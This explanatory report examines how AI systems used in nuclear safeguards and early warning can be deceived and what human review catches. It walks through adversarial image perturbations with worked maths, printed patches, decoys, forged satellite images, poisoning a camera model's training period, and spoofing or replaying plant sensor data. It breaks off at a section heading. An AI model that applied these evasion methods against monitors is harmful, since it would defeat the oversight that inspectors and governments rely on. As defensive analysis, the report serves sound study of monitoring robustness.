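# How AI Systems That Monitor Nuclear Weapons and Materials Can Be Deceived, and What Human Oversight Can Catch

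## What nuclear monitoring systems do and where deception can enter

Nuclear monitoring means watching nuclear weapons, nuclear material and the plants that handle it, so that governments and inspectors learn of a broken commitment or an incoming attack in time to respond. It relies on satellites, surveillance cameras, radiation detectors, seals on containers and the plants' own accounts. These produce more data than people can go through, and inspectorates have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for the first sorting. Here, AI mostly means software that has learned from examples to tell one kind of image or reading from another. The state or plant operator being watched (the monitored party) often owns the building where the camera is installed, and may want to hide something from the software or make it report something that is not there.

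### Three kinds of monitoring

Verification means checking whether a state keeps its arms control or non-proliferation commitments. Under an arms control treaty, states agree to limit or give up weapons, and each wants evidence that the others have done so. *IAEA Safeguards and Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (Hibbs, 2024) describes work based on the premise that future disarmament must be verified to be credible.

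Safeguards are the most extensive form of verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, uses them to check that no one diverts nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. They apply in 192 states, according to *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role* by Kristine Madden, an IAEA evaluator. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

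Inspectors compare what a state declares with their own measurements and with everything else they can find, including trade data, scientific papers and satellite pictures, so no single camera or image decides a case. National intelligence services do a related job, called proliferation detection, without the other state's consent. This is harder because the signals are faint, the events are rare, and there are few past cases for a model to learn from (Borders, Glenski and colleagues, 2021, *Report on Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection Workshop*).

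Early-warning satellites and radars watch for missile launches so that a national leader can learn of a nuclear attack before the warheads land. The leader has only minutes to assess a doubtful warning, whereas a safeguards inspector with a doubtful image can ask for another one or travel to the plant.

### What AI does now, and what is still a proposal

In January 2020, the IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop* presented the use of AI in safeguards surveillance to participants as an open question. By the middle of 2025, the agency had authorised deep-learning review of surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Deep learning trains large layered networks on examples. The same document describes machine learning that helps collect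 and rank open-source information, and a chatbot for administrative support that runs offline on the agency's own computers.

Euratom, the European Union's safeguards inspectorate, has gone further with video and is rolling out a tool that flags footage in which something relevant may have happened. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that the tool cut the number of events needing close manual review in a six-month period from 700 to 11, a 98% reduction. The Centre, the European Commission's science service, built the tool and says it still catches everything that matters. That claim rests on validation with inspectors, and good results on ordinary footage do not show how well the tool works when an operator is trying to defeat it.

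Many other uses are still only proposals. Another IAEA workshop, in January 2025, suggested exploring models that handle images and text together to spot unexpected movements, and building internal benchmarks for satellite imagery to test whether a model works under the agency's own conditions. Researchers at three American national laboratories want to apply machine learning to the readings of unattended instruments. In *Applied machine learning for next generation nuclear safeguards*, Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues think such methods can outperform traditional ones, though they concede that operators find the new methods hard to interpret and that much more development is needed.

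The pressure to adopt these systems comes partly from staffing limits. In NDTV's *Nuclear Plants Were Hacked, Working To Prevent It*, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi points out that the agency cannot hire 50 more inspectors each time a new reactor starts up. He also promises "human-in-the-loop guarantees", meaning that experts review what the software produces. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, which summarizes the 2025 workshop, likewise says that AI cannot replace analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions.

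The public record is much thinner for treaty verification and early warning. No published account shows a trained model checking compliance with a treaty that limits warheads, and governments say little about the software in their warning systems. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, held with 32 experts on nuclear security and technology. The experts hoped the technology could improve confidence in attack warning and open faster routes to arms control.

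### How an image becomes an alert

Most of these systems are built around a classifier, a program that takes an image or a set of readings and scores how strongly it resembles the thing of interest. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes the European tool, which has two parts. A large vision network, already trained on other pictures, turns each image into a long list of numbers that summarise its shapes and textures. A small classifier then uses that list to give a yes-or-no answer. Inspectors train a separate classifier for each camera and each area of interest, because equipment such as cranes looks very different from one plant to the next.

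The simplest classifier of this sort multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score *s* between 0 and 1. To train it, developers run it on labelled examples ("cask moved", "nothing moved") and adjust the weights until the scores are high for the first kind and low for the second. Radiation readings go through the same steps, except that the list starts as detector counts.

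A score is not yet an alert. Someone has to choose a threshold *t*, and the system raises an alert whenever *s* is at least *t*. Suppose a camera records 700 events in six months and 10 of them are genuine movements of nuclear material. With invented but plausible scores, three choices of threshold might give this:

| Threshold | Alerts | Genuine movements caught | Genuine movements missed | False alarms |
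|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 9 | 1 | 31 |
| 0.2 | 210 | 10 | 0 | 200 |

A miss is a false negative, and a false alarm is a false positive. The scores of genuine and harmless events overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly, and moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error tends to increase the other. Reducing both at once requires a better model or better data.

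Where the threshold should sit depends on what each error costs. If the score is an honest probability, the expected cost of staying silent is *s* times the cost of a miss, and the expected cost of an alert is (1 − *s*) times the cost of a false alarm. An alert is worth raising when

*s* > *F* / (*F* + *M*),

where *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. If missing a diversion is 99 times as bad as wasting an inspector's time on an empty video clip, the threshold belongs at 0.01. In early warning this calculation gets very uncomfortable, since a false alarm might start a nuclear war and a miss might leave a country unable to answer one.

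A score of 0.01 means a 1% chance only for images that resemble those the inspectors used to train and test the model. The formula assumes this resemblance, but a deceiver can choose an image specifically to get a very low score. The formula's result would not show that this had happened.

### One image, from the pond to the decision

In a hypothetical case, a camera watches the pool where a reactor's spent fuel cools, and the operator has declared no activity for the week. One evening a crane lowers a transport cask into the pool and lifts fuel out. The camera records this, and the footage either stays on site for an inspector to collect or is transmitted to the IAEA's headquarters or a regional office. The model then scores the footage. If the score exceeds the threshold, an analyst views the footage, compares it with the operator's declaration, and passes any mismatch to colleagues. They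 weigh it against seals, measurements and other evidence before the agency decides whether to ask the state for an explanation. False data can enter this process at four places.

Deception can first enter through the scene in front of the camera, where the monitored party has the most freedom. It runs the plant, so it decides what the camera records, when work happens and what a cask looks like. If it disguises an object or stages a movement, the camera produces an authentic image of a misleading scene.

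The next place deception can enter is the sensor, where someone can tamper with the camera or replace it. A cruder method is to stop the camera from working. In September 2026, Egypt Independent's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026) carried a CNN report that the IAEA was asking the UN to hold Iran to account over its safeguards obligations. Losing a camera is serious, but inspectors know it has happened, whereas successful deception leaves the camera running and gives them no reason for suspicion. The IAEA notes that state and regional authorities have supplied cameras and associated hardware for equipment that they and the agency use jointly, and have helped to develop software that analyses the data. Such sharing saves money and is no sign of bad faith, but it means that an inspectorate has to check for itself that it can trust equipment from the monitored side.

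The third place deception can enter is transmission. Replacing true readings or records with false ones is called spoofing, and the standard defence is authentication, which is technical proof that data came from the stated sensor and that no one changed them afterwards. The IAEA has been moving towards collecting data directly from cameras and radiation sensors where it can, which leaves fewer intermediate machines where someone could substitute false data. Authentication cannot detect a staged scene, however, because the camera did record that image.

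Deception can also begin during training. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from so that it later makes the errors the attacker wants. The familiar method is for an outsider to add bad examples to a dataset. But a surveillance model that serves a single camera has to learn from that camera's own view, and the monitored party works in front of the camera every day. An operator who made some suspicious-looking movement routine during the training months could teach the model to treat it as normal without touching a file. The European tool also copies labels from a few images to similar ones so that inspectors do not have to label each by hand, which means an early labelling error could spread. No one has reported such an attack on this tool, and its long testing period with inspectors is a sensible guard against ordinary mistakes of this kind.

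How much the monitored party controls depends on the instrument. With commercial satellite images, the monitored state usually controls only the scene, because a private company owns the sensor and the IAEA can choose images directly from the provider's catalogue. Images that come through third parties or the open internet are less secure. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) describes how a Swedish state agency hid a government organisation's headquarters on aerial photographs by pasting trees and fields over the buildings. With plant records, the monitored party writes all the original entries, and checking begins only when an inspector measures something.

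### What the deceiver wants, and whom the deception fools

Concealment is meant to make the system miss a real event by pushing its score below the threshold, while false alarm deception pushes the score of something harmless above it. Parada and colleagues say a state could use forged satellite images for either purpose, to hide its own illicit work or to make another state look guilty. In the second case, the deceiver is a third party and the monitored state is the victim. For early warning systems, the experts whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed worried about false information that prompts a mistaken nuclear retaliation, and also about campaigns that make a president doubt reports of a real attack.

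The two aims interact because an inspectorate that fears concealment will lower its alarm threshold, which makes false alarms easier to provoke. A monitored party could then provoke so many that tired inspectors raise the threshold again or stop looking closely.

Whether a human reviewer helps depends on whom the deception fools. Machine-only deception fools the model but would not fool a person looking at the same data. The best-known type is the adversarial example, an input slightly and deliberately changed so that a model misreads it. Researchers have demonstrated this many times on ordinary images. Shared deception, such as a good decoy, fools both the model and the person. Human review of the same image then adds little, and inspectors need a different kind of evidence, such as a broken seal or a radiation measurement that does not fit.

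Deception that fools only the machine can still get past people, because inspectors concentrate on the events the model flags. In the European example, 11 events out of 700 go to close review. An inspector who opens a wrongly flagged clip will see the mistake, but if a trick makes the model pass over a real event, that clip is left among the other 689, and an inspector who would have recognised the cask immediately may never look at it. Reviewing alerts therefore protects much better against false alarms than against concealment, unless inspectors also sample the clips the model rejected.

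The ease of deceiving a system also depends on what the deceiver knows about its model. Someone who has the model can calculate which change to an image lowers the score most. Without it, they have to experiment on a substitute and hope that the result carries over, or learn from how the real system reacts. A plant operator does not normally see the scores but does see when inspectors come back with questions, which provides slow and noisy feedback. If the tool contains a large vision network that anyone can download, the deceiver can already get part of the model.

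In a human-machine team, an AI system and people divide a task and check each other. This requires more than having a person approve the final output. Shaw and colleagues report the concern that a "human in the loop" may be necessary but insufficient for nuclear command, because other technologies can corrupt the information the human uses to decide.

People disagree about where to start in protecting these systems from deception. Some would secure the data and the model first, so that false readings and poisoned examples never reach the analyst. Others would rely on teams of people and software, because they think the two make different mistakes and can catch each other's. A third group would limit AI's role, especially in warning of nuclear attack, where there may not be time to discover that an alert is false.

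## Deceiving AI with altered images, camouflage and decoys

The most direct way to deceive an image classifier is to change the image. Someone with access to the digital file can alter its pixel values, which works almost every time in laboratory tests. A plant operator without that access has to alter the scene instead, using printed patterns, tarpaulins or dummy equipment, and these methods have had much less consistent results in published tests.

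### Why a tiny change can flip a classifier

Take the simplest classifier from the previous section, a weighted sum, and let the numbers in it be the pixels themselves. The image has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Some weights are positive and some negative, and their average absolute size is 0.01. To lower the total, an attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total slightly, and together they lower it by

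10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2.

The usual formula for turning a total *z* into a score is *s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). If the attack lowers the total from 1 to −1, the score falls from 0.73 to 0.27. That is below the threshold of 0.5, so the system no longer raises an alert, although no pixel has changed by more than 2% of its range, or about five of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital picture.

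Random noise of the same strength would barely change the total, because its effects would mostly cancel. If all the weights are the same size, the typical shift is √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. A classifier can therefore work well on grainy footage and still fail when an attacker makes changes that are no larger than the noise.

Deep networks respond approximately linearly to small changes in an image. An attacker can work out how to change an image to mislead a network with almost the same calculation that developers use to train it, but adjusts the image instead of the network's weights. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, credit Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy with one of the founding accounts of these altered images, called adversarial examples, published in 2014.

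### The smallest change that works

Moving every pixel by a fixed amount is cruder than it needs to be. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner framed the attack as a search for the smallest change that still forces the wrong label. Write *x* for the original image, *δ* for the change and *t* for the label the attacker wants. The problem is then to

minimise ‖*δ*‖, provided that the model labels *x* + *δ* as *t* and every pixel stays between 0 and 1.

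Here ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change, usually the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The condition on the label is awkward for a computer to work with, because a label switches abruptly and gives no hint of whether a small adjustment has helped. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a penalty that falls gradually:

minimise ‖*δ*‖² + *c* · *f*(*x* + *δ*).

The function *f* measures how far the model's output for *t* is below its highest output for any other label, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. The constant *c* sets the balance between the two terms. If *c* is too small, the search barely changes the image and the model still labels it correctly. If *c* is too large, the change is bigger than necessary. The attacker therefore looks for the smallest *c* that works.

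In the toy case, with a starting total of 1 and weights of equal size, the best solution changes each pixel's value by just over 0.01, about half the change in the first attack. This brings the score just below 0.5. Woo and Lee note that the method became a standard benchmark for how robust a model is.

### Sandia's cooling towers and cylinders

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation programme, tried the method on images relevant to safeguards. Farley, Gastelum and Shead (2022), in *Deep Deception*, used a model that recognised hyperboloid cooling towers, the curved concrete towers beside many power stations. After the researchers changed a picture of a tower almost imperceptibly, the model labelled it "NOT Hyperboloid Cooling Tower". They also made the model report a tower in a picture that it had correctly labelled as having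 none. The method therefore worked for both concealment and false alarms, without any change to the model.

A 2023 follow-up by Farley and Katinas, also called *Deep Deception*, moved on to images of cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. A model that overlooked a cylinder in camera images could miss an undeclared delivery. The test images came from Limbo, a collection of real and computer-generated pictures. Sandia built it because, as Gastelum, Shead and Marshall explain, public pictures of safeguards-relevant objects are rare. Farley and Katinas altered a subset of the images in ways the eye could not detect, and a highly accurate model misclassified every one. They also fooled the model with images that contained more than one object of interest, and demonstrated a countermeasure based on the Fourier transform.

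A 100% success rate measures the model's weakness under conditions that suit the attacker. The chance of success at a real plant depends on the attacker's access. Farrell's *Evasion Attacks*, another Sandia briefing, lists access among the things an attacker has to assume. The standard Carlini and Wagner attack requires the model's weights or a close substitute. The attacker also needs a way to change the file after the camera records it and before the model scores it.

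An attacker can sometimes meet the first requirement. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* that the target may use open-source software, or that an attacker may get a copy of the software and reverse-engineer it. But an attack built on a substitute detector may fail against the real one. Du and colleagues report that attacks built for YOLOv2, a well-known detector, do not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, or vice versa.

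The second requirement is harder to meet. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argues that an intruder on the network that runs the model could usually do something far more destructive than adjust pixels. It makes an exception for cases where one service collects the images and another processes them, because an attacker could then change the images in transit. Safeguards often work this way, with the camera in a plant and the review in another country. Authentication is meant to protect the images in transit, so an attacker would have to act before the camera signs the image or after the inspectorate has checked the signature.

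Someone in that position could also swap the whole clip for an uneventful one, which would fool a human reviewer too. The tiny change is easier to deny, because if a reviewer later opens the clip and sees a cylinder that the software missed, it looks like an ordinary software error. The rest of the system's performance can also look normal. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) cites a study in which Bai and colleagues made a model misread one chosen class of object in aerial images while its accuracy on the other classes stayed within 2% of normal.

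### Patterns printed for a camera overhead

A deceiver can sometimes mislead the model by changing the scene, without access to the image file. *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (Waltzman and Szayna, 2019) cites an experiment in which researchers rotated a revolver and a vision system labelled it a mousetrap. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern designed to lower or raise a model's score when it appears in the picture. Its designers run an optimisation like the earlier one, but they change only the pixels inside the patch, by any amount. They average over many rotations, sizes and brightness levels so that the pattern does not depend on one exact view, and they penalise colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

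Du and colleagues tested this on real cars. They put a patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof, or laid strips 3.2 metres long on the ground around the car, and photographed the cars from the tenth floor of a building and from a drone 60 metres up. Without patches, their detector scored two parked cars above 0.9. Roof patches lowered those scores to 0.32 and 0.40, and strips lowered another car's score from 0.91 to 0.29.

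Those cases were illustrative, and the averages, which Woo and Lee reprint, vary more. With a patch in place, cars kept between 20% and 75% of their normal score, depending on the car, the light and the position of the patch. At the upper end of that range, a car that normally scores 0.9 would still score about 0.67, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would find it.

In Woo and Lee's simulations, the strips cut the score by 86% and the roof patch cut it by 73%. In the field, the roof patch generally worked better. Woo and Lee suggest this is because the patch moves with the car and stays aligned with it, whereas small errors in placing the strips spoil their effect.

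When they also simulated rain, fog, snow and changes of light, the strips cut the score by 78% instead of 86%, and the roof patch cut it by 64% instead of 73%. The bad weather weakened the detector more than it weakened the patches. The detector's average precision, a measure that counts both missed and false detections, fell from 56% to 34% on cars with no patch. Woo and Lee conclude that designing patches for bad weather does not help the attacker, since such patches lowered the scores less. But these patches lowered the detector's average precision slightly more, so the conclusion depends on the measure used.

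By contrast, Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at the American research organisation RAND, reported that the physical attacks they tested in the Californian desert were "entirely ineffective". They filmed a Jeep from a drone, mostly at 400 feet (about 120 metres), and tested patches against four versions of the object detector Faster R-CNN. Glare, dust and trees interfered with both the patches and the detectors. The researchers think the danger from adversarial examples may be overstated, but they warn that they did not explore the possible settings systematically, judged some results by eye, and did not tune any of the detectors for the site.

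The disagreement probably comes from differences in camera height and familiarity with the scene. Access to the model does not explain it, because each team built its patches with full knowledge of the detector it attacked. Du and colleagues optimised their patterns on hundreds of photographs of the same street and car park where they later tested them. The RAND team made its patterns from existing image collections and tested them in a new landscape, with the camera two to three times as high. A plant operator would also know the scene, because it can photograph its own site, but it could not lower the satellite.

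Shrestha and colleagues used simulated vehicles to measure how viewing angle and height change the effect of a printable roof decal. Within 10 degrees of straight overhead, the decal made one model miss 29% of the vehicles it otherwise found, and beyond 60 degrees it made no difference. In near-vertical views, the decal's success rate fell from 69% at heights of 19 to 30 metres to under 4% at 50 to 63 metres.

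Shrestha and colleagues then printed the decal and photographed it on die-cast model vehicles, at distances scaled to match the simulation. It failed in all 21 usable pairs of pictures. This doesn't rule out the 12% success rate the simulation had predicted, because even a decal that worked 13% of the time would fail 21 times in a row about once in twenty attempts. They make no claim about full-size vehicles outdoors.

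Low resolution also makes it harder to deceive AI that analyses satellite images. At 5.6 centimetres per pixel, an example resolution given by Shrestha and colleagues, a decal 2 metres wide spans 36 pixels. In one collection of satellite images that the RAND team used, each pixel covers 30 centimetres, so the same decal would span fewer than 7 pixels and most of its pattern would blur away. To span 36 pixels at that resolution, a decal would have to be almost 11 metres wide, which fits on a building but not on a car.

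A printed pattern may deceive AI more easily through a fixed camera inside a plant than through a satellite. The camera points at the same wall every day, while nobody can predict a satellite's next image in enough detail to tune a pattern to it. Shrestha and colleagues found that a printable decal tuned to a single picture could make the AI miss 26% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. A decal designed to work for every vehicle, height and position hid only 3% on the same pictures. Applying this result to plant cameras is an inference from tests on vehicles, and the lighting and objects in front of a safeguards camera still vary.

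### Camouflage and decoys

Much of a patch's effect comes from covering part of the object. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, a plain grey square defeated the model in 8% of cases, and an optimised decal of the same size defeated it in 13%. Against four other detectors, the optimised pattern succeeded at most 2.6 percentage points more often than an ordinary marking of the same size. Many earlier studies did not make this comparison, so their success rates may partly reflect the effect of putting any object on a car.

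A deceiver may not bother with mathematically designed attacks if a plain cover achieves much of the same effect. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study for the US Department of Defense, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues find that many attacks meant to hide objects are infeasible to design and deploy because they require too much knowledge of the target. They conclude that ordinary methods can be cheaper and more practical, and often work better. Several of these researchers also ran the desert test, so the two studies are not independent.

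At a nuclear plant, camouflage could be a tarpaulin over a cylinder or a roof over a loading bay. A decoy could be an empty cylinder that draws inspectors' attention to the wrong building. Neither requires any knowledge of the model, and a software update does not undo either one.

Sights that fool AI can also fool people. Waltzman and Szayna tell a story about a US tank brigade whose computer vision system mistakes grenade flashes for cannon fire, so its crews shoot at their own side. They based the story on a real event in which the tanks had no such system.

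A convincing decoy costs more to build when inspectors use several kinds of sensor. A painted steel cylinder can pass for a uranium cylinder in a photograph, but it has the wrong weight and gives off none of uranium's radiation. A dummy reactor would also need to release heat. Parada and colleagues note that commercial satellites can observe vapour from cooling towers and steam discharged into nearby water, which analysts can use to estimate how much nuclear material a plant uses or produces. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining data from different sensors, which makes an attack much harder.

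### Models that read images and text

The IAEA's 2025 workshop suggested exploring vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and answer in words. Each one contains a vision network, so small changes to the pixels can still deceive it.

Later research has studied overhead images. *GeoThreat* (2026) covers targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the false answer. These attacks are meant to transfer from one model to another, which a deceiver would need if they had no copy of the inspectorate's model. *AirflowAttack* (2026) covers infrared images, using disturbances modelled on warm air.

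*From Clouds to Hallucinations* (2026) is about how atmospheric effects in an image can mislead AI systems that look up reference material before they answer, so that they retrieve the wrong material. Parada and colleagues describe this kind of lookup as a partial remedy for language models' tendency to make things up. If an altered image can steer the lookup, the reference material becomes a source of error. An analyst would also have little reason to be suspicious of thin cloud in a satellite picture.

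Shrestha and colleagues tested attacks that alter the scene itself. Their targets included CLIPSeg, a fairly small model that marks whatever object the user names in words. An ordinary cargo marking, with no optimisation, made CLIPSeg miss about a third of the vehicles it had found before. Optimised decals raised that to between 42% and 56%. At least for this model, a good part of the failure required no skill from the attacker.

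### Fabricated satellite images

A forger can also fabricate a satellite image of something that never existed, without changing anything on the ground, and generative AI has made this easier. Since the IAEA buys many of its images directly, a forgery is more likely to arrive through a third party. The agency's statute invites its members to pass on useful information, and some of its investigations of undeclared nuclear activity began with an outside tip. Parada and colleagues say that the agency never takes such material at face value. Its checks depend on what it receives, and range from comparison with its own safeguards data to "google searches and common sense", a phrase they take from a book by Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the agency.

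Suppose a state circulates a forged satellite image of a new 150-metre cooling tower on a rival's territory. Even if the tower and its surroundings look perfect, the forger has to make them agree with facts outside the image. For example, the place, date and time fix the sun's direction and its angle above the horizon, which determine the direction and length of the tower's shadow. The length is the tower's height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle, so on level ground the shadow would be 179 metres long with the sun at 40 degrees and 87 metres with the sun at 60. Every other shadow in the image has to match, and a real satellite must have been overhead at that moment.

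A forged image of a tower must also be consistent with images from other dates, because a tower takes a long time to build. Earlier images of the site should show foundations and cranes, and later ones should still show the tower. IAEA analysts already routinely compare images from different dates to look for changes that a state has not declared. The agency acquired 1,768 satellite images in 2023, and it can use several groups of satellites with different kinds of sensor. The forger cannot control what other companies' satellites recorded that week.

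Forging an image to hide something looks simpler, because the forger can reuse last month's picture of an empty field. But a genuine image from any other provider would expose the forgery and raise the question of who supplied it. Forgery is most likely to work for small, brief events, such as a lorry stopping at a gate for an hour, because no other satellite may have passed over in that time.

### What a person looking at the same image would notice

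The table lists each deception, assuming that a trained reviewer looks at the same image as the model. The judgements in the third column are about what the image contains, not whether real reviewers would notice it under time pressure.

| Deception | What the deceiver needs | Would it fool a person too? | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny pixel changes | The image file, and the model or a close substitute | No: the object is in plain view, though the alteration is invisible | Authentication, or a person's own reading of the image |
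| Printed patch | A surface in view, and the model or a close substitute | Usually not: the object is still recognisable and the pattern looks odd | A view from another angle |
| Cover or camouflage | Control of the scene | Partly: a person may see the cover but not what is under it | A visit, a seal or a radiation measurement |
| Good decoy | Control of the scene | Yes | Weight, radiation or heat |
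| Fabricated satellite image | A way to get it to the analyst | Yes, if the analyst has nothing to compare it with | Other providers, shadows and earlier images |

RAND's argument that deceivers will prefer the easier methods is persuasive for the battlefield, where a tank under a net only has to escape notice until it moves. The argument is weaker for safeguards. An operator who hangs a tarpaulin in front of an inspectorate's camera will have to explain it, and inspectors may visit. A change that fools only the software will raise no questions unless someone happens to view the clip. An operator with access to the model therefore has a reason to fool the software instead, even though this is more difficult.

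## Deceiving AI with false sensor readings and corrupted training data

Inspectors also learn about a plant from numbers, such as weights, flow rates, temperatures and the operator's own accounting records. An operator who has removed nuclear material can falsify these numbers. If software learns from examples what normal numbers look like, the operator can also try to corrupt those examples. Even without tampering, a model can miss a real loss if its training data contained nothing like it.

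### How a false record hides missing material

Nuclear material accounting resembles stocktaking in a warehouse. For each part of a plant and each period, the operator calculates

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the month with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg. It should have 90 kg left, but the stocktaking finds only 88 kg:

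100 + 50 − 60 − 88 = 2 kg.

If the operator enters the closing stock as 90 kg, the balance comes to zero, which hides the missing 2 kg. Entering the shipments as 62 kg would also hide the loss, but it's riskier because the customer's records show that only 60 kg arrived. The false closing stock goes undetected until an inspector weighs the containers.

An operator may not have to falsify anything if the measurements are imprecise. Suppose each of the four figures has a standard deviation of 1%, and the errors are independent. The standard deviation of the balance is then

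√(1² + 0.5² + 0.6² + 0.88²) ≈ 1.5 kg.

A plant that had lost nothing would appear to be missing 2 kg or more about one month in ten. If the errors were half as large, this would happen about once in 200 months, and the operator could hardly blame a real loss of 2 kg on chance.

Such precision is expensive at large plants. The IAEA spends a considerable amount on running an on-site laboratory for it at Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant. According to Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning for Unattended Safeguards Monitoring*, the agency has long wanted to do without laboratories like this.

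### Data from the operator's own instruments

Plants already record temperatures, pressures and tank levels to run safely. These readings don't measure nuclear material directly, but they are often more precise than direct measurements. According to *The Power of Priors*, a Sandia National Laboratories study (Shoman and Honnold, 2022), attempts to use them for safeguards date back to at least the 1980s and have had mixed results.

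Part of AI's appeal is that inspectors could use it to analyze all their data together. At enrichment plants, they now check for each kind of breach separately. *Limitations for Data-driven Safeguards at Enrichment Facilities* (Shoman and Honnold, 2022) points out, for example, that the scales that weigh uranium cylinders do not help inspectors spot excess production. In *Pattern Of Life Analysis Of A Facility Under Nuclear Safeguards*, researchers combined several data streams from a Los Alamos facility where IAEA inspectors train, and identified the facility's activities more accurately than they could from any single stream.

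Relying on these instruments is risky because the operator owns most of them. Even the IAEA's online enrichment monitor, which measures the enrichment of uranium gas in a pipe, depends on accurate temperature and pressure readings. Shoman and colleagues note that the operator may supply those readings. The agency could install its own sensors everywhere, but Sternat and Phillips (2021) explain that many of its systems are extremely expensive because their data need authentication. They were testing an array of inexpensive sensors at an American fuel fabrication plant, with a machine learning algorithm to interpret the readings.

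The gap is widest at research reactors with hot cells, the shielded rooms where staff handle highly radioactive material by remote control. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Data Analytics Methods for Verifying Nuclear Facility Operations* calls these sites a primary route for diverting plutonium. The IAEA has to verify the operators' declarations but has few tools for doing so independently.

### Making the false readings agree

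In *Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Safeguards-Relevant Activities and Spoofing*, Grimes, Otto and Wilson (2022) of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory studied how hard it would be for an operator to falsify plant data without getting caught. Using several kinds of example data from a nuclear facility, they developed an algorithm to detect the signatures of particular activities, then used machine learning to assess how difficult it would be to hide those signatures by spoofing. They assumed that inspectors could authenticate some of the instruments, so the operator could falsify only the others.

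A simple tank shows why that assumption matters. Liquid flows in at 100 litres an hour and out at 90, so the tank should gain 10 litres an hour. If the operator secretly draws off another 5 litres an hour, the tank gains only 5. The operator could hide this by raising the outflow reading to 95, but the next tank's gauge will show that only 90 arrived. The operator must then falsify that reading too, and so on, until it reaches an instrument it cannot falsify. If it can falsify every instrument, it can send inspectors a complete and consistent record that shows nothing wrong.

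In *Diagnostics Using Nuclear Plant Cyber Attack Analysis Toolkit* (2023), researchers used a simulated power reactor and changed the readings for water level and feedwater flow in a steam generator, keeping them within about 10% of normal. They found that checking readings against the conservation of mass and energy will almost always reveal this kind of spoofing. Their slowest detection method was also the most robust, and always gave the right diagnosis unless the attacker had altered every channel at once. An outside hacker would struggle to do that, but a plant operator has access to every channel.

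Attacks are harder to detect in realistic data. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (2025) used data from 214 sensors and setpoints in a test loop at Argonne National Laboratory. In 243 experiments with simulated attacks on this data, the best of four detection methods had an average area under the curve of 0.785. This means that, given one attacked and one normal stretch of data, the method would rate the attacked one as more suspicious about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

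An operator can also replay old readings. A recording from a quiet week is physically consistent because it shows what really happened that week. *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025) studies a reactor that produces more than 2,000 signals. It selects nine important ones and creates six datasets that replace progressively more of them with old recordings. As more signals are replayed, fewer genuine ones remain that could conflict with the recordings.

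If no suitable recording exists, a machine learning model trained on the plant's data could generate fake readings. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, discusses the use of such readings in attacks on industrial equipment. False data could hide an attack from a detector or set off so many false alarms that staff start ignoring them.

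### Misleading a digital twin

A digital twin is a computer model that runs alongside a plant and uses its sensor data to predict what should happen next. Shoman and colleagues describe a similar method for safeguards. Developers train an algorithm on past data to predict the output of one part of the plant. Another algorithm then decides whether the difference between the prediction and the actual reading looks normal.

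*Exploiting Internet of Things (IoT) Data Streams* (Plachinda and Reyes, 2022), a study from Idaho National Laboratory, describes how an attacker who intercepts and alters the data sent to a plant's digital twin can make the twin's predictions differ from what the plant is doing. A state could use this to hide the diversion of material or the misuse of a plant. The study offers a model that combines physical and digital parts as a testbed for exploring the danger.

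Researchers have already shown that malware in a hospital can intercept lung scans in transit and add a realistic tumour to those of a chosen patient, as Kegelmeyer (2023) describes in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Kegelmeyer considers this attack realistic, unlike most early research on altered images, which gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and control over every pixel. The hospital attacker needs medical knowledge and access to the network. A plant operator already has the equivalent knowledge of its own plant, but would also need access to the data before anyone authenticates them.

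### A loss the model has never seen

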